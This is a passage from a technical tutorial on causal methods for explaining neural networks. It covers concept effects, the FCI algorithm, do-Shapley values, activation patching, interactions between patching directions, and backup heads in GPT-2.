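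Suppose the hospital's network reads a scan instead of two numbers. The scan shows how severe the case is and whether the patient received the treatment, and the predictions still follow 10 − 2T + 6S. A radiologist labels every scan for treatment but not for severity. In the labelled data, predictions are 1.6 days longer for treated patients, and nobody can adjust for severity, although every scan shows it.

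Adjusting for the pixels doesn't help. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) notes that pixels are effects of the concepts, so an analyst cannot simply hold them fixed. No treated patient has the same scan as an untreated one, because the treatment shows in the scan. The radiologist could label severity later, but the network may also use something that nobody thought to label, such as the lighting. As Sani and colleagues stress, a user who picks the concepts generally can't know whether the list is complete.

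### A share of zero for a concept that matters

Sani and colleagues show what an omission can do to a Shapley value. In their example, a network's output depends on three concepts:

Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂

The true label affects all three concepts, and Z₂ and Z₃ also affect Z₁. The Shapley values use marginal filling, which draws the unrevealed concepts from the whole population. Consider an image in which Z₁ equals its average. The term μ₁Z₁ then gives Z₁ no credit, so only the product matters. If Z₁ comes before Z₃, revealing it changes the expected product from E[Z₁Z₃] to E[Z₁]E[Z₃], a fall equal to their covariance. If Z₁ comes after Z₃, revealing it changes nothing. Each happens in half the orders, so the correct value is

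−½ × μ₀ × Cov(Z₁, Z₃)

For example, let μ₀ = 1, and let Z₁ and Z₃ be both 0, both 1 or both 2, with equal probability. The average of their product is 5/3, and the product of their averages is 1. In an image where Z₁ = 1, its value is therefore −1/3.

Suppose nobody listed Z₃. The paper's calculation then holds Z₃ at this image's own value throughout, so replacing Z₁ by its average has no effect and Z₁ gets exactly 0. If the calculation instead averaged over Z₃ without ever revealing it, Z₁ would get −2/3, twice the correct value. An analyst who doesn't know about Z₃ cannot tell that either answer is wrong.

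### A graph with room for hidden causes

Sani and colleagues propose identifying only which concepts cause the network's predictions, without measuring their effects. They apply the fast causal inference (FCI) algorithm to the concept labels and the predictions.

FCI begins like the PC algorithm from the previous section, which removes the links between variables that are independent and then looks for collisions. PC assumes there are no hidden common causes. Without that assumption, the variables that separate a pair may not be neighbours of either, so FCI runs another round of tests with wider sets of variables, as *Comparison of strategies for scalable causal discovery of latent variable models* explains. It then works out the directions of the links again and applies further rules until no rule changes anything.

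The result is a partial ancestral graph, in which each end of a link has its own mark. An arrowhead at a variable means that this variable does not cause the one at the other end. A plain end means that it does, and a circle means that the data don't determine whether it does. Sani and colleagues add the background knowledge that a prediction cannot cause the content of an image, so every link to the prediction has an arrowhead at the prediction's end.

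| Link between concept Z and prediction Ŷ | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause, but the two share an unrecorded one |
| Z o→ Ŷ | Z may be a cause, and hidden confounding is possible |
| No link | The two are independent, at least with some other concepts held fixed |

Z may affect Ŷ through another concept on the list, so a missing link between them doesn't always mean that Z is irrelevant. Even if the graph contains Z → Ŷ, a hidden common cause may add to their association. *Score matching through the roof* (2024) mentions "visible" links, for which the graph does rule out confounding.

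Data can reveal a common cause that nobody measured. Suppose the hospital's records also show which of two doctors was on duty, and the network ignores treatment and predicts 10 + 6S. The rota is unrelated to severity, but one doctor treats more readily than the other. Treatment is then associated with both the duty doctor and the prediction, but the duty doctor is not associated with the prediction. If treatment affected the prediction, the doctor would too, by changing who gets treated. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at treatment, and the link becomes T ↔ Ŷ.

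With the original formula, 10 − 2T + 6S, the duty doctor does affect the prediction. All three variables are associated with one another, whatever else is held fixed, so FCI removes no links and returns T o→ Ŷ. Treatment really is a cause here, but the graph can't confirm it. (The duty doctor is an example of an instrumental variable, which under further assumptions can even reveal the size of the effect.)

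FCI needs a richer pattern to establish a definite arrow. *Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms* describes a "Y" structure, in which two unrelated variables both cause X and both become independent of the result once X is fixed. A hidden common cause of X and the result would prevent that independence, because fixing X would create an association between the hidden cause and the two recorded causes.

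### Shapes, birds and X-rays

Sani and colleagues first tested the method on artificial images, where they knew the answer. The images contain horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. A random label makes both kinds of bar more likely, vertical bars make horizontal bars more likely, and horizontal bars and circles make triangles more likely.

Their classifier detects the four shapes and combines the detections in a logistic regression to predict the label. The coefficients are 1.56 for horizontal bars, 1.28 for vertical bars and less than 0.1 for circles and triangles, with an intercept of −1.83. If the detections are yes-or-no, the total is positive only when both bars are present, so the classifier returns 1 for those images and 0 for the rest. It was right on 77.89% of 20,000 images.

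The researchers then left horizontal bars off the list, as an analyst might by mistake. Triangles then look important, because the equations that generated the images imply that the classifier should return 1 for about 62% of images with a triangle and 22% of those without one, even though adding a triangle never changes its answer. FCI correctly linked triangles to the prediction with a double-headed arrow, which also indicates that the list lacks an important cause. It marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

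This success depended on the circles, which have the same role as the duty doctor. They affect triangles but are unrelated to the prediction. Without them, triangles, vertical bars and predictions would all be associated with one another, and FCI couldn't have excluded triangles as a cause. *Score matching through the roof* states that, in general, all of FCI's rules for directions depend on collisions, so it can't orient any link where there are none.

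The second experiment used photographs of birds. Sani and colleagues combined species into nine groups, such as gulls and woodpeckers, and trained a network that identified the group correctly in 86.57% of test images. The photographs came with 312 yes-or-no attributes, which the researchers merged into 26 features. They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often each feature appeared as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape did so most often.

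The third experiment used a network trained to detect pneumonia on 240 chest X-rays, half of them from pneumonia patients. The network correctly classified 74.55% of 55 test images. The concepts were seven findings taken from the radiologists' written reports. Over 100 resamples, three findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (something denser than air in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung), were stable causes or possible causes, while masses and nodules were not.

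Pixel-based methods can't separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as a wing's shape and its pattern. Sani and colleagues also ran SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around each prediction), and both highlighted large parts of the bird or the lung. A highlighted wing doesn't show whether its shape or its pattern matters.

The evidence that FCI found the right concepts is weaker. The researchers find it reassuring that the selected findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia, but clinical relevance only makes the findings useful to a network and doesn't show that this network uses them. The stability score also adds definite and possible causes together, so a concept whose link was undecided in every resample would get a perfect score.

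How the X-rays were selected creates a further problem. The 120 control images all came from reports with no findings, so all seven labels are 0 in each. Every image with a finding therefore comes from a pneumonia patient. A network that detected pneumonia from a sign not covered by the labels would still give higher scores to images with findings. Versions of FCI can represent associations caused by selecting cases, but Sani and colleagues treat selection as irrelevant for their purposes.

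### What the graph takes for granted

FCI's main assumption is faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only if the structure of the graph makes them so, not because effects happen to cancel. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) explains that, under this assumption and with perfect information about independence, FCI's full set of rules recovers the most informative graph that the data allow.

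The two fair coins from the first section violate faithfulness. Both affect the output every time, but each on its own is independent of it. FCI would remove both links and leave the output without any causes. Exact coincidences like this are rare, but with limited data a near-coincidence is enough to cause the same error, because a test will miss a very weak association. In the simulations of *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012), near-violations became much more common as the graph gained loops (ignoring the direction of the arrows). Concepts that influence one another in many ways produce such loops.

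Sani and colleagues also assume that no listed concept determines another. This matters for the two jitter measures in the Parkinson's data, because DDP is always three times RAP. Fixing either measure fixes the other, so each is independent of the prediction given the other. FCI would therefore drop both, even if the network relied only on them.

FCI can also miss links when the sample is small. In the bird experiment, it held up to four features fixed at a time. Four features with five values each have 625 combinations, so even all 3,538 images would provide fewer than six per combination on average. With so little data, a test will often fail to detect an association that exists, and FCI then treats the features as independent. A missing link is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it looks, particularly for rare findings in 240 X-rays.

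Even when every assumption holds, the graph doesn't show effect sizes, and almost all of its edge marks may be circles. Sani and colleagues accept these limits and suggest adding background knowledge, for example that certain concepts can't cause each other. Where a link stays undecided, an analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong a hidden common cause would need to be to explain the association.

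### When somebody knows the graph

An analyst who already knows the graph, including where the hidden common causes are, can sometimes measure effects despite them. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, use this to compute what they call do-Shapley values. The value of a set of variables is

v(A) = E[Y | do(the variables in A take their actual values)]

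This is the same formula as for causal Shapley values, except that Y can be an outcome nobody can recompute at will, such as whether a customer cancels a subscription. Each v(A) then has to come from recorded data.

An input's effect can be recovered from the records only if the causal graph allows it. Jung and colleagues prove that it does if no variable is connected to one of its own direct effects by a chain of hidden common causes. Suppose a patient's ward affects both treatment and blood pressure, the network reads only those two, and nobody recorded the ward. Every route from the ward to the prediction runs through a recorded variable, so adjusting for blood pressure gives the effect of treatment. But if severity is the unrecorded variable, as in the scan example, it affects both treatment and the prediction directly. The condition fails, and no formula can recover the effect from the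 records. Average predictions of 12.8 and 11.2 days could also come from a network in which treatment adds 1.6 days and severity has no effect.

Do-Shapley values work when hidden causes only connect the listed variables to one another. Concepts usually don't meet this condition. An omitted concept matters because the network uses it, so it affects the prediction by a route that includes no listed concept. Sani and colleagues call do-Shapley values promising but note that nobody knows the correct graph in their setting.

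With Jung and colleagues' criterion, the condition can be checked without going through all 2ⁿ sets of n variables, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows that checking each variable on its own is enough. To estimate the values, Jung and colleagues use weighting, regression, or a combination of the two. Like the DR-learner, the combination remains accurate if one of its two models is wrong.

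The combined estimator was tested on simulated data with three variables. The table gives the correlation between the variables' estimated ranking and their ranking by true do-Shapley values, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the reverse order.

| Graph | Combined estimator | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Some hidden common causes | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| No hidden common causes | 0.8 | −0.74 |
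| Variables don't affect one another | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The comparison shows that the estimator recovers the true do-Shapley values and that conditional Shapley values can differ badly from them. It can't show that do-Shapley values are the better explanation, because it uses them as the standard.

Y can be either the real outcome or the model's output, and the choice needs care. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that do-Shapley values for the real outcome can differ greatly from causal Shapley values for the model's output when the outcome causes the features. For instance, pneumonia causes fluid around the lungs, not the reverse, so the fluid would get a do-Shapley value of zero when Y is the disease, even if the network relies heavily on the fluid.

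### Changing one concept in the image

Anyone who can submit new images to the network can test a concept more directly by changing it and seeing whether the prediction changes. Sani and colleagues mention two cases. In one, researchers compared photographs of skin lesions with and without violet markings, and found that the markings affected how often a commercial network classified a lesion as cancerous. In the other, a Google image service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", but changed the label to "monocular" after someone crudely lightened the skin.

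Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as the average result of such edits:

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

Here C is 1 if the concept is present, and everything else about the image stays the same. This is an average causal effect, with a concept in place of an input. It requires no adjustment set, because the edit changes no other concept, listed or not. CEBaB did the same for restaurant reviews by paying people to rewrite them.

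People can't easily repaint thousands of photographs, so Goyal and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short random code and generates a new image from that code. The network also takes the class and the concept as inputs. Two images generated from the same code and class, but with different values of the concept, should differ only in the concept.

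They tested this on three sets of images that they had deliberately confounded. In the first, the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and red was more common in one class. In the second, it had to tell bathrooms from showers, and some of the pictures had an object pasted in. The researchers could make exact edits to the images in these two sets, so they knew the true effect. In the third, the classifier sorted photographs of celebrities into women and men, and the concept was blonde hair. TCAV, which also appeared in the CEBaB comparison, here gives the share of images in which moving the network's internal values towards the concept would raise the class score.

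| Images and concept | Frequency in the two classes | True effect | Generated pairs | Raw averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 (estimate) | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
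| Faces, blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 (estimate) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the classifier ignores colour, but the raw averages still differ by about 0.2 because 60% of red bars are horizontal and only 40% of green ones are. The estimates from the generated pairs are close to the true effect in every row. The comparison with TCAV is not entirely fair, because TCAV measures a share of images rather than a change in the output, but its score of 0.76 for a colour that has no effect is still misleading.

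The results for faces are weaker evidence because the "true" effect there comes from StarGAN, another image-editing network, and the two generators could have the same errors. A second version of the method, which edits an existing image instead of generating both images in the pair, did much worse on bars and rooms. With red at 99% and 1%, it returned 0.30 instead of 0.58.

A generator can also learn the confounding it is supposed to remove. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in the training images, asking for a bicycle may produce a car as well. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a dummy concept assigned at random should have none. On coloured digits, the estimated effect was 0.152 for the class, out of a maximum of 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy concept. They say failing a check suggests the estimate is badly wrong,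 but passing both doesn't prove it right.

### Letting one concept change another

Editing only one concept in an image misses any effect that concept has through the others. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) combines generated images with a causal model of the concepts. To find the effect of ageing, for example, the causal model predicts how much more likely grey hair and glasses become, a generator produces faces with each combination, and the classifier labels them.

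Effects are measured by the probability of sufficiency, the chance that a change would be enough to switch the classifier's decision. The table covers celebrities whom the classifier had labelled young.

| Change | Probability that the label becomes "old" |
|---|---|
| Make the person old | 0.972 |
| Add grey hair | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove makeup | 0.000 |

The effect of grey hair was much larger for men (0.580) than for women (0.181). The researchers acknowledge that the generator drew grey hair poorly, which may have contributed to some of the label changes.

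A second classifier judged attractiveness. For young women without makeup whom it had labelled unattractive, adding makeup was sufficient to change the label with probability 0.353 if the other concepts stayed the same, and 0.410 if the causal model also let makeup change how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows appeared. These probabilities correspond to the direct and total effects from the section on inputs that cause others. Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because it doesn't depend on how detailed the list of concepts is. For example, the direct effect of age is its whole effect on the prediction if age is the only concept listed, but zero if the list also includes every visible sign of age.

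The framework still needs a complete list of concepts, however. It assumes that the listed concepts have no hidden common causes and are independent of everything else in the image. Bjøru and colleagues explain that if two concepts are correlated in the training images and only one is listed, the generator may learn to change both, and the explanation will attribute the combined effect to the listed one. The classifier may have learned the same correlation from the same images, in which case the explanation could hide the kind of fault it was supposed to find.

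Erasing a concept inside the network does not require a generator. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, 2026) uses such erasures to find the smallest sets of concepts causally relevant to a prediction, or to a behaviour shared by a collection of images.

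## How are the effects of units inside the network measured?

Erasing a concept inside a network changes the values of some internal units, which affects the output only if the output depends on those units. The units that affect the output are hard to identify because a unit can be active whenever the output is high without contributing to it.

The hospital's network has two hidden units, h₁ = T + S and h₂ = S − T, and returns 10 + 2h₁ + 4h₂. Suppose training also gave it a third unit, h₃ = S, with a weight of zero in the output. Changing h₃ would not change any prediction, but h₃ can look like a strong driver of long predictions because they average 14.4 days when it is 1 and 9.6 days when it is 0. This difference arises because severity activates h₃ and separately raises the prediction through the other two units.

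Severity is therefore a confounder, but adjusting for it can't work because h₃ is 1 for every severe patient and 0 for every mild one, which leaves no overlap. The same problem arises in any network that computes without randomness, because a unit can't vary once the analyst holds the whole input fixed. Adjusting for the other hidden units fails here too, because h₃ is always half the sum of h₁ and h₂. The analyst therefore has to change an internal unit's value to find out what the unit does.

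The same problem arises in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of words or word fragments. Each layer contains a small feedforward network and several attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. The feedforward network and the heads each add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

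According to *COMPASS* (2026), properties such as truthfulness can be read from the activations of several attention heads, but intervening on only a few of those heads changes the answer. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) gives a similar example for layers. Observational data in the prompt suppressed a language model's estimates of causal effects. The model attended to these data most in layer 7, but replacing activations there did not reduce the suppression. Replacing activations in the middle layers, where the model attended little to the data, removed the suppression completely.

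### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a unit's value with the value it has on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose two similar inputs that lead to different outputs, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the network on the Louvre sentence and save its internal values.
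3. Run it on the Colosseum sentence, but overwrite one unit with its saved value.
4. Record how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for the other units.

Overwriting a unit's value is an intervention. The value no longer depends on the input sentence, so the analyst doesn't need an adjustment set or overlap.

The hospital's network predicts 16 days for a severe untreated patient (h₁ = h₂ = h₃ = 1) and 10 days for a mild untreated one (h₁ = h₂ = h₃ = 0). Copying h₁ from the severe patient's run into the mild patient's run raises the mild patient's prediction by 2 days, copying h₂ raises it by 4, and copying h₃ doesn't change it. Researchers often divide such a change by the difference between the two original predictions, here 6 days, so that 0 means none of the difference is recovered and 1 means all of it is.

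The results depend heavily on the choice of inputs, because patching only finds units that respond to the difference between them. If the first patient is instead severe and treated, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, copying h₁ adds 4 days and copying h₂ adds none. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would reveal where the network stores the language, but could miss the units that recall the city.

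The measured effect of a patch also includes everything that happens downstream. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, patched a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. While it processed the sound of rain, they replaced the output of the first layer's feedforward block with its value for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the classification changed. Patching the second or third block also changed it, so each block's output is enough to switch this one classification, but later layers do much of the computation that turns that output into an answer. A variant called path patching lets the change reach only one chosen unit, which separates direct influence from influence through other units.

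Ablation, the simpler alternative to patching, sets a unit to zero or to its average value. This removes everything the unit contributes, whereas patching changes only what differs between the two inputs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ranks evidence in five levels, from weakest to strongest: correlation, information readable from a unit, an effect under intervention, a specific causal contribution, and a role in the mechanism. An ablation that changes the output provides only the third level of evidence.

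### CRAFT and the misled medical network

Most work on activation patching does not discuss confounding explicitly, but *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by it. The paper studies two ways that medical networks fail when answering questions about an image. In the first, a misleading sentence overrides what the image shows. In the second, the relevant part of the image is hidden, but the network gives a diagnosis instead of answering "unknown".

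Their causal graph has arrows from the image, the text and the network's weights into the internal layers, and from there to the answer. It also has an unobserved variable U, which stands for things such as word overlap between question and answer, ambiguity in the image, and coupling between image and text. The equation for each layer is

hₗ = fₗ(hₗ₋₁, image, text, weights, U)

U opens a back-door path from a head to the answer, so a head may be active during mistakes without causing them.

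To block that path, CRAFT runs the network on the same image and question without the misleading sentence, saves the internal values, and copies them into the run that includes the sentence. The effect is measured on the margin δ, the log-probability of the wrong answer minus that of the right one. Each layer gets the score

|δ with the sentence − δ without it| − |δ after patching − δ without it|

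which is large if patching that layer undoes most of the sentence's influence. Within the high-scoring layers, the method then scales each head's output almost to zero. It selects heads whose removal greatly reduces the influence of the misleading sentence but does little damage on ordinary inputs.

The procedure for hidden evidence is similar, but it weakens whole layers before testing single heads. In Hulu-Med 4B, a medical network with 1,152 heads, the procedure selected six heads for each failure. The heads that let text override the image were in the middle layers, and those that suppressed "unknown" were in the last few.

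The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the misleading sentence on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images.

| Network and position of the sentence | All heads intact | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B, before the question | 44.6 | 40.8 | 14.4 |
| Hulu-Med 4B, before the answer | 98.2 | 98.7 | 70.3 |
| InternVL3.5 4B, before the answer | 60.6 | 77.7 | 19.4 |

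On a second dataset, when the image was partly hidden, removing the other set of heads raised Hulu-Med 4B's rate of "unknown" answers from 37.9% to 65.2%, while removing random heads raised it to 45.5%. For InternVL3.5 4B, removing the other set raised the rate from 22.6% to 32.3%.

These effects are large, and Zhu and colleagues measured them on cases they had not used to select the heads. The random control is weaker than it could be because it matches only the number of heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* also uses controls from the same layers, which helps rule out that removing any heads at that depth would have the same effect.

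Removing the heads also harms ordinary performance more than the paper suggests. The paper describes clean accuracy as virtually unchanged because hardly any answers went from correct to wrong, but its appendix defines that measure on the cases with misleading text. On clean inputs that Hulu-Med 4B had answered correctly, removing the first set of heads lowered accuracy to 96.4%, and removing the second lowered it to 90.7%. Removing random heads lowered it somewhat more. Some of the restored caution may therefore be a general reluctance to answer, even when the image is clear.

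### Can the confounder be unobserved?

A network with fixed weights gives every unit the same value each time it processes the same image and text. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) describes such a network as a structural causal model whose only outside variable is the input, with "no extra randomness inside the network". On this view, CRAFT's U adds nothing once the graph includes the image and text.

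CRAFT's own description of the network supports this. Zhu and colleagues describe each transformer layer as the previous layer plus the outputs of its heads and feedforward block, and U appears only in their causal model. Word overlap and visual ambiguity are properties of the text and image, and the coupling between text and image is part of the computation. Zhu and colleagues rely on this in their proof, where they argue that U varies between the paired runs only through the presence or absence of the misleading sentence.

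If the network samples its answer from its output probabilities, it does so after the units' activations have been computed, and the sampling doesn't affect CRAFT's margin, which uses the probabilities themselves. The weights can't be a confounder either, because they are the same in every case.

So U is better understood as unlabelled variation in the input, like the severity in the previous section's scan example, which was visible in every image but missing from the radiologist's labels. Such variation does confound a comparison of active with inactive heads, so Zhu and colleagues are right to intervene. Their intervention works for the same reason it would with an observed confounder, so its success is not evidence that anything hidden affects the network.

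The measured quantity is a total effect of the head, because later layers respond to the patch. A controlled direct effect, the term used in the proof, would require holding the other units fixed. The proof is correct about confounding for any fixed replacement value, including the near-zero values used to select heads, but setting a head to zero measures something different from restoring its clean value. In both cases, the rest of the network still processes the misleading sentence, which can change how much the head matters.

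### Two directions of patching, two effects

Researchers usually call the input on which the network shows the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other input "corrupted". They can patch in either direction. In denoising, they run the network on the corrupted input and set one unit to its clean value, to test whether that unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, they run it on the clean input and set one unit to its corrupted value, to test whether that unit is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

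Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions measure different causal effects. Let Y(rest, unit) be the output when the rest of the network starts from one input and the unit has its value from another. Denoising gives the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Noising gives what they call the natural indirect effect:

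NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

The difference between them is the interaction:

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

so NIE = PIE + INT. (The indirect effect in the section on inputs that cause others kept the input at its baseline, so it corresponds to the PIE.)

Interaction can arise because the residual stream carries information around every unit. Patching a head changes only that head's contribution to the stream, while the other heads and the earlier layers still contribute their usual values. Suppose the output depends on one head and on the information that bypasses it, each of which is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. They could combine as an AND, where the output is 1 only if both are 1, or as an OR, where the output is 1 if at least one is.

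| Bypass | Head | Output, AND | Output, OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 |

With AND, restoring the head alone leaves the output at 0, so the PIE is 0 − 0 = 0. Corrupting it alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the NIE is 1 − 0 = 1, and the interaction is +1. With OR, restoring the head alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so the PIE is 1 − 0 = 1. Corrupting it alone leaves the output at 1 because the bypass is sufficient, so the NIE is 1 − 1 = 0, and the interaction is −1. Patching in only one direction therefore makes the head appear irrelevant in one of the two cases.

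Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what determines the size of the interaction. If the output is a smooth function of the residual stream,

INT = (change in the unit) × (average curvature) × (change in the bypass)

where the curvature is the Hessian from the section on average causal effects, averaged over the region between the four runs. For AND, the output is the product of the two values, so the curvature is 1 and the interaction is 1 × 1 × 1. For OR, the output is their sum minus their product, and the curvature is −1. The hospital's network simply adds its hidden units, so the curvature is zero and both directions of patching agree.

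### How often the two rankings disagree

The formula implies that very similar inputs produce little interaction. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several language models by NIE and by PIE, then correlated the two rankings. In the name-identification task, the model must complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

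| Task | Corrupted input | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name identification | The names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Name identification | Three new names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name identification | Three new names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Comparing years | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
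| Comparing years | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The pattern fits the theory. The low rank correlations could overstate the disagreement about important heads, because they also include the many heads with almost no effect, whose order may be close to arbitrary. But the individual scores show that important heads do change rank.

Researchers often test patching methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr has compiled from human-written code, because the correct explanation of each one is known. Of 129 such programs, 99 had negligible interaction (below 0.00001) for every unit and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable separately, so the effects of a unit and its bypass usually add. A method that does well on these programs may therefore still fail on a trained language model.

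### Backup heads

Name identification in GPT-2 small is one of the best-understood behaviours of a language model. An earlier study traced it to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Name-mover heads copy the correct name to the answer, and other heads detect which name occurs twice and steer the name movers away from it. There are also backup heads, some of which act like name movers. The study found these only by removing whole groups of heads at once.

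The table shows the effects of some of these heads, measured on 1,000 pairs of sentences in which the corrupted version has three different names. Each effect is the change in the score of the correct name relative to the wrong one, and the numbers in brackets are ranks among all 144 heads.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12) |
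| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 | 0.11 (20) |
| Layer 9, head 0 | Backup | 0.08 (12) | −0.10 | −0.02 (128) |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Detects repetition | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 | 1.08 (2) |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Steers name movers | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 | 1.21 (1) |

Noising, the more common direction, makes the strongest name mover look minor and the second strongest look harmful. It also lowers the four backup heads that resemble name movers from ranks 4–12 to 15–128. Denoising, in contrast, shows almost no effect for the heads that detect repetition, because their signal is useless unless the rest of the network is also processing a sentence with a repeated name.

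A negative interaction shows that something else in the network reduces a head's effect, but it doesn't identify what. If each backup head were one side of an OR and the name movers were the other, removing the name movers should make the backup heads matter more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it made almost no difference for three of the four. Removing the name movers did increase the effects of other backup heads, including one whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

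Because units interact, their individual scores also don't predict the effect of changing several together. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting only the heads outside the circuit lowered the score by 1.44, so these heads help the model when the circuit is working. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the output towards the wrong name, and corrupting them too raises the score by 1.08.

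### Interaction is not confounding

In the AND and OR examples, the NIE and PIE differ because the head has one effect when the rest of the network is in its clean state and another when it isn't. The difference is not due to confounding, which makes an observed association differ from an effect. The experimenter sets the head's value instead of observing an association, so there is no back-door path to block, and the network is deterministic, so each of the four outputs is exact.

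Similarly, in the hospital's second network, f = 10 − T + 6S − 2TS, treatment has a larger effect on severe patients than on mild ones. Assigning treatment by coin toss would remove all confounding, but this difference would remain.

This limits what CRAFT's proof can guarantee. Suppose either of two heads is enough to carry the misleading sentence to the answer. Removing only one changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero and CRAFT selects neither, even though removing both would fix the mistake. Such redundancy might partly explain why Hulu-Med 4B still followed 70% of the sentences placed just before the answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the sentence reaches the answer by a shorter route outside the selected heads. Removing heads in pairs would help distinguish between these explanations.

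Measuring a single unit's interaction takes only the four runs in the table, so reporting both directions takes little computation, but testing every combination of units is impossible in a large network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as information instead of trying to eliminate it, since a large value indicates that a unit's importance depends on the choice of inputs or on other units.

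### When a patch creates an impossible state

Patching can also put the network into a state that no input would produce. In the hospital's network, copying h₁ = 2 from a severe treated patient to a severe untreated one leaves h₂ at 1. An input would need a severity of 1.5 and half a treatment to produce both values. The network then predicts 18 days, which is longer than its prediction for any patient.

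Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions commonly give a layer values unlike its natural ones. For example, if the natural values fill a circle, combining the horizontal position of one point with the vertical position of another can give a point outside it. The researchers tested three popular intervention methods on real networks, and each produced values measurably further from the natural ones than natural values are from one another.

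Such divergence is often harmless, for instance if the later layers are insensitive to the direction in which the values moved. It becomes a problem when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build a network with three ReLU units that assigns a case to class A if any of them is active. They then try to turn class B cases into class A by adding the average difference between the two classes to the layer below.

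| Case | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Both patched cases change to class A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is never active for a natural member of either class. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the patch had reproduced how the network recognizes class A. The same hidden activity can also leave the output unchanged in one context and change it in another, so testing a patch in a few contexts may not reveal it.

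*Position* (2026) lists the absence of such dormant circuits among the assumptions patching studies need. It is unclear how often this assumption fails in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute in which one group showed that patching can succeed through a dormant pathway and another questioned how common this is.

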